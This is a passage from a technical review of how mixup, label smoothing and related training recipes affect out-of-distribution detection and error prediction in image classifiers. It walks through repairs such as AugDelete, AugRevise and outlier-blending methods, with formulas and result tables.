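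This last step is an inference, because the measurements use only ImageNet pictures and, like the earlier measurements of RegMixup's clusters, do not show where the features of unseen classes fall. Krumpl and colleagues also left RegMixup out of this analysis, so it is unclear whether the clean images in RegMixup's training prevent the compression.

The mechanism is easier to follow for ReAct, which caps high activations in the last feature layer before computing a score, usually the energy score. In an ordinary network, known-class pictures activate the units of this layer at a fairly constant average level. Unseen-class pictures activate them less on average but much more unevenly, with some very high values. Capping therefore lowers the activations of unseen-class pictures more than those of known-class pictures. Mixup, CutMix and v2 gradually change this pattern, so the cap no longer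 removes the right values. Krumpl and colleagues tried six cap levels for each network and chose among them with held-out pictures that included unseen classes, so a badly chosen cap can't be the main reason for the failure. The energy score is also weak by itself on the v2 network, where it fell almost to chance in the tests by Xiong and colleagues.

KNN is harmed less because it ignores the length of the features. GRAM uses many layers and depends less on the last one. Krumpl and colleagues found both comparatively stable across recipes. The KNN result agrees with the CIFAR-10 test by Choi and colleagues, in which mixup harmed the energy score and helped KNN.

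### Vision transformers

ResNet-50 is an old design, and many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. In an appendix, Krumpl and colleagues ran the 21 detectors on four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting unseen classes. KNN, GRAM and a version of the Mahalanobis score performed comparatively well, while detectors that reshape activations, such as ReAct, did much worse than on an ordinary ResNet.

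Four networks are too few to separate the effect of the recipe from that of the architecture. Each was trained with a different method, and detectors developed on ResNets may not suit transformers, regardless of the labels used in training. The result supports the claim that accuracy does not guarantee detection, but it provides almost no evidence about mixup.

The results are more complicated in a larger study, *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024), which compared 296 vision transformers that differed in pretraining and in settings such as augmentation, weight decay and learning rate. The study tested them on the near-OOD set NINCO and on synthetic images that any good detector should reject.

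For transformers trained only on ImageNet, the older view holds up well. With MLS, the strength of the correlation between accuracy and detection on NINCO was 0.88, and stronger augmentation tended to improve both. Differences in design might explain the correlation in the earlier work, but they cannot explain it here because the study covers only two closely related architectures. Transformers may need strong regularisation to learn well from ImageNet alone, so many of these networks may still be in the range where a better recipe improves both accuracy and detection, like the ResNets below 76%. This explanation is a guess, and the study does not separate mixup from the other forms of augmentation in this group.

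The correlation mostly disappeared among transformers pretrained with CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions. These networks were then trained further on ImageNet, about half with mixup and about half with label smoothing. The soft labels are only one possible cause, because the learning rate, the augmentation and the length of training also varied, and CLIP features differ from those of ordinary classifiers to begin with.

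Müller and Hein also give a reason not to treat scores based on features as generally safe. With pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, the Mahalanobis score accepted fewer than 30% of the NINCO pictures in the best cases, the lowest rate in the study. With CLIP pretraining, feature-based scores commonly accepted over 90%, and MLS did better. (The ImageNet-21k result may be a little flattering, because the larger collection could include classes that NINCO counts as unseen. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet itself.)

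The Mahalanobis score, which uses the network's features, could also fail after a small change in training settings. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, most of those fine-tuned on ImageNet with a learning rate of 0.01 rejected almost all the synthetic images. With a learning rate of 0.03, every network accepted at least 30% of them. Accuracy again did not predict these failures. Some of the networks that failed were among the most accurate in the study, at over 84%, while other networks with about 79% accuracy made almost no errors on these images.

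### Medical images and text

Krumpl and colleagues, Müller and Hein, and Pinto and colleagues all used classifiers of everyday photographs. Thulasidasan and colleagues measured calibration when they applied mixup to text, but they tested the detection of unseen classes on photographs. None of these results shows how mixup affects the detection of a new disease in a scan or a new topic in a message.

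The result may differ for a classifier trained on less varied images than ImageNet's, such as a medical classifier trained on only one kind of scan. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue that training on such narrow data compresses the features into the few directions that separate the known classes. They argue that the network then loses the directions that would show that a picture comes from a different source, so scores based on distances or logits become less sensitive to such a change. Mixup also reduced the number of directions in which the ResNet-50's features varied, so it might make this problem worse. But Yang and colleagues study narrow training data, not mixup, and they look at changes in the type of image more than at new classes.

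## Do soft targets hide the classifier's own errors?

A medical classifier can fail because a scan shows a disease that was not in its training data, or because it mistakes one known disease for another. A doctor should see the scan in both cases. Many deployed systems decide this with one threshold on one confidence score, so correct answers have to score higher than both unseen classes and mistakes on known ones.

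A method that detects unseen classes well may still be poor at detecting a classifier's mistakes. If a network classifies a cat as a dog, an OOD detector should accept the picture because cats are a training class. Failure prediction, which uses confidence to separate a classifier's correct answers from its errors, should reject it.

### Selective classification

In selective classification, the classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every coverage. Suppose a classifier labels five pictures, and the threshold drops far enough to accept one more at each step:

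| Coverage | Confidence of the newly accepted picture | Correct? | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | Yes | 0% |
| 40% | 0.90 | Yes | 0% |
| 60% | 0.80 | No | 33% |
| 80% | 0.70 | Yes | 25% |
| 100% | 0.60 | No | 40% |

The average of the five risks, called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is 19.7%. Lower is better. If the two errors had the two lowest confidences, the AURC would be 13.0%, the best possible for a classifier with this accuracy. The difference of 6.7 points is the excess AURC, which measures the ranking separately from the accuracy. AUROC can also measure the ranking, with correct answers in place of ID inputs and errors in place of OOD inputs. Here it is 5/6, or 83%.

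Confident errors raise the AURC most, because they count at almost every coverage. If a classifier gets only one of the five pictures wrong, but is most confident about that one, its AURC is 45.7%.

### Detectors that overlook mistakes

In their study of 56 ResNet-50 networks, Krumpl and colleagues split the ID pictures into those that each network classified correctly and those that it misclassified. They wanted to check a suspicion from earlier work that detectors separate only the correctly classified pictures from unseen classes, and confuse the misclassified ones with them. These are average AUROC values:

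| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct ID against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

The suspicion is largely right about MSP and wrong about GRAM. GRAM scores a misclassified picture of a cat as familiar just as reliably as a correctly classified one, so it is no better than chance at finding the network's mistakes.

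The middle column hardly matters for a system that should reject both mistakes and inputs from unseen classes, because such a system doesn't have to rank one above the other. If the two are equally common, the AUROC for separating correct answers from all failures is the average of the other two columns, which is 87.7 for MSP, 76.1 for KNN and 69.9 for GRAM. MSP, the usual baseline, is clearly the best of the three at this combined task, but its lead over GRAM shrinks to about a point if almost all failures come from unseen classes.

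Other detectors have the same weakness. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that ODIN, energy, ReAct and the max-logit score (MLS) were generally worse than the MSP baseline at failure prediction, and that popular detection methods were also worse on ImageNet. To see how this can happen, suppose a picture has logits of 8 for cat, 7.5 for dog and −1 for each of eight other classes. Its large top logit suggests a familiar kind of picture, but the answer "cat" has a probability of only 0.62. A second picture has a logit of 6 for cat and −1 for everything else, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. MLS ranks the first picture higher, which is the wrong order for catching mistakes, though it may be right for detecting unseen classes.

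### Why label smoothing makes errors harder to find

Xia and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace the problem to the gradients of the logits. By the gradient given earlier, smoothing adds a downward push of $\beta(1-1/K)$ on the predicted class's logit if the prediction is correct, and an upward push of $\beta/K$ if it is wrong. If the prediction has a probability $q$ of being correct, the average downward push is

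$$\beta\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.089 for a prediction that is 99% likely to be correct and 0.05 for one that is 60% likely. Smoothing therefore suppresses the top logit most when the prediction is most likely to be correct, which brings correct and incorrect predictions closer together.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, also report that label smoothing makes networks overconfident about pictures they misclassify. Their analysis splits the loss into parts. The smoothed loss is the ordinary loss plus

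$$\beta\left(z_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} z_c\right)$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the right class. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, this term pushes the cat logit down although it is already too low, and so works in favour of the mistake. Zhou and colleagues propose penalising the largest logit instead of the right class's logit. The penalty then has the same strength whether the prediction is right or wrong.

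Both arguments concern how pushes during training differ between right and wrong predictions. That difference matters directly only while the network still makes errors on its training data, because a network that classifies every training picture correctly gets the same downward push on all of them. ImageNet networks commonly still make such errors, but networks trained on CIFAR often do not.

If the network fitted smoothed targets perfectly, the ranking of its predictions would not change. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the best probability for the predicted class is $0.9q + 0.01$, which still increases with $q$. But smoothing changes the spacing of the logits. Suppose the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally. With one-hot labels, the best gap between the top logit and the rest is 9.1 at $q = 0.999$ and 6.8 at $q = 0.99$. Smoothing reduces these gaps to 4.50 and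 4.41. An error of 0.1 in a logit is then enough to rank the riskier prediction first, so most ranking errors should occur among the most confident predictions.

Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing degraded selective classification across a range of tasks and architectures. Their tests included ImageNet and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. They left mixup for future work, but it has a similar asymmetry. A blended label lowers the target for the heavier image's class, but if the network wrongly predicts a class that is not in the blend, the target for that class is 0 with or without blending. Whether this asymmetry carries over to clean photographs is an open question, as it was for the largest logit.

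### Dividing by the length of the logits

Xia and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance without retraining, through logit normalisation. One subtracts the average logit from all the logits and uses the score

$$\frac{\max_c z_c}{\lVert z \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_c |z_c|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

where $p$ is a number chosen on held-out pictures. Wei and colleagues fixed the length of the logits during training, whereas this method changes only the score of a finished network.

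Suppose a correct prediction matches its smoothed target exactly, with a top logit of 4.06 and −0.45 for each of the other nine classes. Its MSP is 0.910. An incorrect prediction has logits of 6 and 3.5 for two classes and −1.19 for each of the other eight. Its MSP is 0.919, so MSP ranks the error higher. With $p = 2$, the normalised scores are 0.95 for the correct prediction and 0.78 for the error. Dividing by the norm removes the advantage of a large top logit and lowers the score when a second class also has a large logit.

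This repair could make unseen classes harder to detect. Dividing by the length discards the overall scale of the logits, and that scale helps the energy score in some networks.

### Mixup and the most confident errors

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested mixup directly. They trained four kinds of network three times each, with MSP as the confidence score. FPR95 is here the share of errors that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct answers. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

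| Network | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, mixup | AUROC, label smoothing | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, mixup | FPR95, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.76 | 86.93 | 81.89 | 45.01 | 41.18 | 44.76 |
| WideResNet | 93.24 | 91.18 | 85.30 | 32.85 | 31.27 | 34.24 |
| DenseNet | 92.87 | 91.17 | 84.45 | 38.20 | 37.88 | 40.20 |
| ConvMixer | 92.02 | 90.25 | 86.01 | 42.32 | 37.57 | 40.99 |

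Mixup lowered AUROC by 1.7 to 3.8 points, and label smoothing by 6 to 9. Yet mixup slightly improved FPR95 on all four networks, and label smoothing changed it by at most two points. At this lenient threshold, the networks trained with soft targets rejected about as many errors as the ordinary ones. Their AUROC can be lower only because they accept more errors at stricter thresholds, which fits the compressed spacing at the top of the logit range. Soft targets would therefore do the most harm in a system that answers only at very high confidence.

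Mixup improved the ResNet-110's calibration but made its errors harder to detect from its confidence. Its ECE fell from 4.1% to 3.0%, while its AURC rose from 1.0% to 1.5%. Zhu and colleagues explain that calibration requires accuracy to match confidence at every level, while failure prediction works best when errors and correct answers never have the same confidence.

They also show that mixup and label smoothing worsened the ECE of the correct predictions alone, and they take this as evidence of poorer separation. This evidence is weak because correct predictions are 100% accurate by definition, so any method that lowers their confidence worsens their ECE, even if it lowers the confidence of errors by more. The drop in AUROC is much better evidence because it compares the confidence of correct predictions with that of errors.

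On CIFAR-100 the verdict on mixup depends on whether one counts its gain in accuracy:

| Network | AURC, ordinary (%) | AURC, mixup (%) | Excess AURC, ordinary (%) | Excess AURC, mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 9.39 | 9.50 | 5.09 | 5.76 |
| WideResNet | 5.20 | 5.05 | 3.02 | 3.20 |
| DenseNet | 6.74 | 6.48 | 3.58 | 3.71 |
| ConvMixer | 7.70 | 7.09 | 4.12 | 3.94 |

Mixup lowered the AURC of three of the four networks but raised the excess AURC of three. In most cases it made fewer errors but ranked them slightly worse. Several of these differences are within the spread between runs. Plain AURC matters more to someone using the classifier because it counts the errors among accepted predictions, and by that measure mixup did little or no harm on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing raised the AURC of all four networks.

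Ordinary training isn't an ideal baseline either. Late in ordinary training of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy kept rising while the AUROC for failure prediction fell. Zhu and colleagues got better results with two methods that look for flat minima, where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much. One averages the weights over the course of training. The other, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights are disturbed. Combining them raised AUROC from 90.8 to 93.8 and cut ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%, so calibration and failure prediction can improve together without soft labels. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, weight averaging also improved the AUROC of MLS more than any other part of torchvision's v2 recipe.

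### What to expect from RegMixup

RegMixup keeps one-hot targets on clean images, so its clean loss does not suppress the top logit of a correct prediction. This should avoid the compression that label smoothing causes, though the mixed loss could still affect the ranking through the features that clean and mixed images share.

There is little direct evidence about how RegMixup affects failure prediction. SURE, a training recipe from CVPR 2024, uses RegMixup for this task but combines it with other methods, including weight averaging and sharpness-aware minimisation. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, those two methods improved failure prediction without any blending, so a good result for SURE is weak evidence of RegMixup's own contribution.

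The split by Krumpl and colleagues helps interpret RegMixup's gains in detecting unseen classes. With MSP, the AUROC against unseen classes is 23 points higher for correctly classified pictures than for misclassified ones, so each additional percentage point of accuracy should add about 0.23 points of AUROC, if the newly corrected pictures are typical. RegMixup made the ImageNet ResNet-50 half a percentage point more accurate, which accounts for roughly 0.1 points of the AUROC gain of about one point that OpenOOD measured. Most of the gain must have come from something other than fewer mistakes, possibly including the extra fine-tuning.

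## How can the loss in detection be repaired or avoided?

A user with a trained classifier can change the detection score or refit the last layer. Anyone who trains the network can also change its loss. Other methods require photographs of things outside the known classes.

### Another score or a new last layer

Changing the detection score takes the least effort because it requires no retraining. On torchvision's v2 ResNet-50, switching from MLS to GEN recovers almost all of the lost AUROC.

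AugDelete keeps the score and corrects the logits. Xiong and colleagues proposed it in 2025 because soft targets had harmed the logits much more than the features. It has three steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished network once and store their features.
2. Continue training the last layer on these stored features, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and one-hot labels. Leave out label smoothing, mixup and CutMix.
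3. Use the new last layer with the old network, whose other layers stay as they were.

The second step takes little compute because the last layer of a ResNet-50 has only about two million weights, and the images don't pass through the network again. Using a tenth of the ImageNet training images brought a large improvement, and the gain levelled off at 20% to 30% of the images.

These results are for ResNet-50, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of how closely an image's features match those of its nearest training images.

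| | v1 | v2 | v2 with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.18 | 80.92 | 80.31 |
| AUROC, MLS | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 |
| FPR95, MLS (%) | 53.02 | 84.75 | 63.11 |
| AUROC, energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | 81.83 |
| AUROC, KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | 79.91 |
| FPR95, KNN (%) | 52.50 | 55.09 | 55.09 |
| AUROC, NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | 77.54 |

AugDelete restores the AUROC of MLS to the v1 level and keeps most of the accuracy gain. The AUROC of KNN does not change, because KNN uses only the features.

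With MLS, the repaired network and v1 have equal averages, but the supplement by Xiong and colleagues shows that the repaired network has a higher AUROC on near-OOD data (78.7 against 76.5) and a lower one on far-OOD data (87.5 against 89.6). It also accepts 56% of the far-OOD pictures, while v1 accepts 38%. KNN on the unrepaired v2 network accepts only 37%. For plainly unfamiliar pictures like these, changing the score from MLS to KNN therefore helps more than refitting the last layer for MLS.

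The benefit also varies by architecture. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, gained ten points of average AUROC with MLS, and its far-OOD FPR95 fell from 79% to 30%. The wide version of ResNet-50 gained 13 points but remained 3.6 points below its v1 weights. The repair was not worthwhile for MobileNetV2. It lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 70.2%, while the older v1 weights have 71.9% accuracy and a slightly higher average AUROC.

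### What a new last layer cannot restore

Refitting the last layer cannot recover a difference between two pictures that the earlier layers have discarded. Krumpl and colleagues found that the features of the v2 network vary far less than those of the ordinary one, which suggests that some useful differences are gone.

After AugDelete, energy and KNN are both within a point of their v1 values, but NNGuide, which combines logits and features, is still nine points below its own. The features have therefore changed more than the small loss in KNN suggests.

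On ImageNet-200, Xiong and colleagues applied AugDelete to networks trained with one change at a time. Label smoothing had lowered AUROC with MLS by 3.0 points, and AugDelete recovered 0.9 of them. Mixup and CutMix together had reduced it by 1.9 points, of which AugDelete recovered 0.7. AugDelete recovered much more of the loss from the full v2 recipe, 4.4 of 5.0 points.

On CIFAR-10, however, the refit networks did better than the ordinary one. Those trained with label smoothing or with mixup and CutMix had average AUROCs of 91.2 and 91.1, compared with 89.3 for the ordinary network, or 89.7 after its own last layer was refit. Soft targets apparently produced better features on this dataset and harmed only the last layer. The supplement's claim that repaired networks remain worse than ordinary ones on all three datasets is therefore wrong for CIFAR-10.

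Fine-tuning the whole network with one-hot labels can change the features, but it did not reliably improve them. Compared with refitting only the last layer, it improved far-OOD FPR95 from 56% to 45% for the v2 ResNet-50, but reduced average AUROC from 86.0 to 82.5 for Swin-T, another transformer. Accuracy was lower for both networks. This fine-tuning leaves out all of the recipe's augmentation, and Xiong and colleagues think the omission damages the pretrained features.

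### Training from scratch with AugRevise

AugRevise changes the v2 recipe itself. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and replaces the mixup loss with RegMixup's loss plus a new term. After training, it refits the last layer with AugDelete.

The new term compares a clean image $x$ with a blend $\tilde{x}$. Let $E(x)$ be the energy score, $\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$, and let $m$ be the weight of the heavier image in the blend, so that $m = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$. The term is a two-way cross-entropy

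$$-(1-Q)\log(1-P) - Q\log P, \qquad P = \frac{e^{E(\tilde{x})}}{e^{E(x)}+e^{E(\tilde{x})}}, \qquad Q = \frac{m}{1+m}$$

where $P$ is the blend's share of the two exponentiated scores and $Q$ is the target for that share. Xiong and colleagues state that the loss makes the largest logit of the clean image $1/m$ times that of the blend. For an equal blend, this would mean twice as large.

The formula gives a much smaller difference. The term is lowest when $P = Q$, which means that

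$$E(x) - E(\tilde{x}) = -\ln m$$

$1/m$ is the ratio of the exponentiated energy scores, so the scores themselves differ by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If a clean image has an energy score of 20, the best score for an equal blend is 19.3, not 10. The term also penalises a gap that is too large, so it does not keep pushing the scores of clean and blended images apart.

The gap in the largest logit can be twice as wide as the gap in $E$. If the network also fits the blended labels, the heavier class in the blend has probability $m$, and its logit is $E(\tilde{x}) + \ln m$. The top logit of a confident clean prediction is almost equal to $E(x)$, so the two logits differ by about $-2\ln m$, or 1.39 for an equal blend. This is still a fixed difference, not a ratio, but it may change the ranking when the logits of clean images and blends overlap closely. RegMixup's own loss does not enforce this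 difference.

The term did have an effect in practice. On ImageNet-200, mixup with the AugRevise loss separated blends from clean images better than RegMixup did, and it raised the AUROC for unseen classes from 87.0 to 87.7. If these runs included the final refit, the refit may explain part of the gain. The larger benefit was that the blending strength mattered much less. RegMixup had fallen to 81.5 at $\alpha = 0.2$, but AugRevise still reached 87.3.

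These are the results of the complete method with MLS:

| Known classes | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, AugRevise | FPR95, ordinary (%) | FPR95, AugRevise (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, AugRevise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.36 | 83.69 | 56.09 | 50.86 | 77.26 | 82.10 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.00 | 87.88 | 46.90 | 41.72 | 86.37 | 87.67 |
| ImageNet | 83.02 | 84.77 | 53.02 | 49.06 | 76.18 | 77.70 |

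AugRevise improved detection and accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. On the CIFAR datasets, much of the gain can be achieved without blending. Adding only TrivialAugment to ordinary training raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 82.4, a gain of about two points, compared with 3.3 for AugRevise. On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.7, compared with 94.0 for AugRevise. TrivialAugment alone did not help on ImageNet-200.

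Other methods also come close to AugRevise without mixup. Training with the logit normalisation of Wei and colleagues and scoring with MSP gives an AUROC of 87.9 on ImageNet-200, the same as AugRevise with MLS, though AugRevise is more accurate (87.7% against 86.0%). On the full ImageNet, ASH on an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 87.0 in the OpenOOD tests. This is two points above AugRevise with MLS but slightly below AugRevise with NNGuide, which reaches 87.2.

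Training a finished v2 ResNet-50 for ten more epochs with AugRevise is a useful compromise for someone who has the training images but doesn't want to start again. Xiong and colleagues report an average AUROC of 84.6, an FPR95 of 54% and an accuracy of 79.9% with this method. AugDelete gives almost the same accuracy but leaves FPR95 at 63%. Training from scratch with AugRevise lowers FPR95 further, to 49%, but that network was trained for only 100 epochs and is two points less accurate.

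### Softening only the wrong classes

Label smoothing caps the probability of the right class and also makes the probabilities of the wrong classes equal. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the cap harms detection while the equal treatment of the wrong classes helps the network learn good features. Their method keeps the second effect and removes the first. It minimises

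$$-\log p_y + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq k}(p_c-\bar{p})^2}$$

where $k$ is the class with the highest probability, $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of the other classes, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. The square root is the standard deviation of those other probabilities.

Suppose a network with ten classes sees a picture of a cat and assigns a probability of 0.90 to "cat", 0.09 to "dog", and the remaining 0.01 equally to the other eight classes. At $\kappa = 5$ the penalty is 0.14. It would be zero if all nine wrong classes had the same probability. It is also zero when "cat" has a probability of 1, so the method sets no limit on the logit gap. In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues applied the penalty only to training pictures that the network already classified correctly, because a strong penalty on all pictures made training break down.

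The tests of adaptive label smoothing split the classes of a dataset into known and unseen ones, for example six and four for CIFAR-10. This keeps the general appearance of the pictures the same in both groups. Over five tests, the average FPR95 of MLS was 30.0% for ordinary training, 38.7% for label smoothing and 29.3% for the adaptive version.

The improvement that Xu and colleagues describe as a clear margin is clear only in comparison with label smoothing. Compared with ordinary training, the AUROC of MLS rose by just 0.1 points, and with CIFAR-100 as the unseen data, FPR95 worsened from 11.5% to 14.0%. The gain was somewhat larger with MSP, whose average FPR95 fell from 38.8% to 36.0%. A stronger penalty of $\kappa = 20$ lowered average FPR95 to 34.0% for MSP but raised it to 32.4% for MLS, so the best strength depends on the score.

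The method had its largest advantage over label smoothing on photographs of diseased rice leaves. With six known classes and four unseen ones, label smoothing at a strength of 0.1 improved accuracy slightly but lowered the AUROC of MLS from 91.4 to 80.6. The adaptive version reached an AUROC of 92.2 with nearly the same accuracy as label smoothing.

### Blending known images with outliers

Outlier exposure, which also trains on pictures from outside the known classes, works less well when an unseen class closely resembles the known ones. A bird classifier trained to assign low confidence to photographs of furniture may still assign high confidence to a new species of bird.

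To fill in the region between such photographs and the known classes, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, blended the two. In their method, MixOE, a known-class image $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier image $o$ give

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)o, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)u$$

where $u$ gives every known class the same probability. The loss is the ordinary loss on clean images plus a weighted loss on these blends. The target has the same form as label smoothing with a strength of $1-\lambda$, but the smoothing now depends on how much of the picture comes from outside the known classes. A clean bird keeps its one-hot label, and a pure outlier gets an even split.

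The tests used four datasets, of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. In each dataset the researchers held back some classes as near-OOD data and used the other three datasets as far-OOD data. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs with each method. For outliers they used photographs from the web, after removing any related to the four subjects. The table shows by how many points each method lowered FPR95 compared with ordinary training and MSP, first for near-OOD and then for far-OOD data. A negative number means detection became worse.

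| Known classes | Outlier exposure | Clean loss and mixup | MixOE | MixOE with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.3 / 27.6 | 3.5 / 8.1 | 6.1 / 20.0 | 8.0 / 28.0 |
| Cars | −3.6 / 12.5 | 3.0 / −2.0 | 6.9 / 12.2 | 12.8 / 12.5 |
| Butterflies | −1.8 / 4.9 | 1.9 / −0.4 | 5.7 / 6.4 | 7.4 / 5.4 |
| Birds | −1.0 / 29.3 | 2.5 / 2.3 | 4.3 / 17.6 | 4.3 / 23.2 |

Outlier exposure helped only with far-OOD data, while MixOE helped on average with both near-OOD and far-OOD data. The figures are averages over three random divisions of the classes, and the results varied considerably between divisions. On aircraft, MixOE's near-OOD result ranged from a gain of 11.5 points to a loss of 2.0. The problem is still far from solved, since both versions of MixOE accepted about 73% of pictures of new bird species.

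The column for the clean loss and mixup shows a test of RegMixup's loss from a year before the RegMixup paper, with $\alpha$ at 1 or 2. This loss blends only images from known classes. It lowered near-OOD FPR95 on all four datasets, though by less than MixOE, and its results on far-OOD data were mixed. The ten extra epochs of training probably don't explain the near-OOD gains, because outlier exposure also had ten extra epochs and got slightly worse.

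Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the targets. When two known classes are blended, the target always assigns one of them a probability of at least 0.5, even if the picture looks nothing like either. MixOE's targets can spread the probability as far as an even split over all the known classes.

Simply adding mixup to outlier exposure reduced accuracy by up to 10%. FPR95 was up to 20 points worse than with MSP on near-OOD data and up to 10 points worse on far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting targets. In their maps of the network's features, some blends of known classes lie in the same place as some outliers, but the loss trains the network to divide its prediction between two classes for the blends and evenly among all classes for the outliers. The maps reduce 2,048 dimensions to two, so groups that overlap on them may be separate in the network,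 which makes the explanation less certain than the drop in performance.

### Blending outliers with each other

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) blend outliers only with other outliers, to make a limited collection more varied. The known-class images are left unblended and keep their one-hot labels. In the main version of the method, diverseMix, a second loss keeps the energy score of known images above one threshold and that of the blended outliers below another.

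Ordinary mixup chooses the blending weight without looking at the images. DiverseMix gives more weight to outliers that the network still mistakes for known inputs. If two outliers have detection scores $S_i$ and $S_j$, the average weight of the first is

$$\frac{e^{S_i/T}}{e^{S_i/T}+e^{S_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. With scores of 8 and 6 and a temperature of 1, the first outlier gets 88% of the weight on average, so the new image resembles the one that is harder to reject.

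Yao and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with smaller copies of ImageNet pictures as outliers, and on ImageNet-200, with the other 800 ImageNet classes as outliers:

| Training | FPR95, CIFAR-10 (%) | FPR95, CIFAR-100 (%) | Near-OOD AUROC, ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD AUROC, ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 58.98 | 80.30 | 82.75 | 88.81 |
| Outlier exposure | 9.66 | 19.54 | 86.86 | 90.51 |
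| MixOE | 14.54 | 27.71 | 83.42 | 90.62 |
| DiverseMix | 1.92 | 8.51 | 86.36 | 91.35 |

DiverseMix performed best on CIFAR, but the test sets there contained house numbers, textures and scenes, so the result is little evidence of how well it detects unseen classes that resemble the known ones. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, plain outlier exposure did slightly better than DiverseMix.

MixOE did worse than outlier exposure in three of the four columns, the reverse of its near-OOD results on birds and cars. The choice of outliers may explain the difference. On ImageNet-200, the outliers come from the other 800 ImageNet classes, which include many objects similar to the known ones, so blends have less of a gap to fill between outliers and known classes. In the bird tests, the researchers had removed all such pictures from the outliers.

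Part of diverseMix's lead over outlier exposure comes from the energy loss. With that loss and no blending, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 16.3%. Ordinary mixup between outliers lowered it to 12.6%, and choosing the mixing weights by score lowered it to 8.5%. The word "provably" in the title refers to a proof that more varied outliers cannot raise an upper bound on the detection error. Lowering that bound does not guarantee a lower error, so the experiments matter more. They also suggest collecting outliers from many categories, since reducing the number of pictures while keeping all 1,000 categories made little difference, but reducing the number of categories made detection much worse.

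### How to test a remedy

The following procedure would show whether soft targets harm a particular classifier and whether a remedy works:

1. Train the network with and without the soft targets, and keep everything else the same. Repeat each version with at least three random seeds.
2. Choose $\alpha$, the smoothing strength and any detector settings without using the unseen classes from the final test. Hold back a few other classes for this purpose, or use outlier photographs after removing everything related to the test classes, as Zhang and colleagues did for MixOE.
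3. Compute several scores for every network, including MSP, MLS, energy, GEN and KNN.
4. Test near-OOD and far-OOD data separately, because a remedy such as outlier exposure may help with only one of them.
5. Report accuracy, AUROC and FPR95, each with its spread over the seeds.

Accuracy is a poor guide in the second step, as the ImageNet-200 result for RegMixup at $\alpha = 0.2$ shows.

A gain is credible only if it is large relative to the variation between seeds. If two methods each have three runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points of AUROC, like the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the OpenOOD tests, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, AugRevise beat TrivialAugment alone by 0.6 points on near-OOD data, which could easily be chance, and tied with it on far-OOD data. Xiong and colleagues ran three seeds but published only the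 averages.
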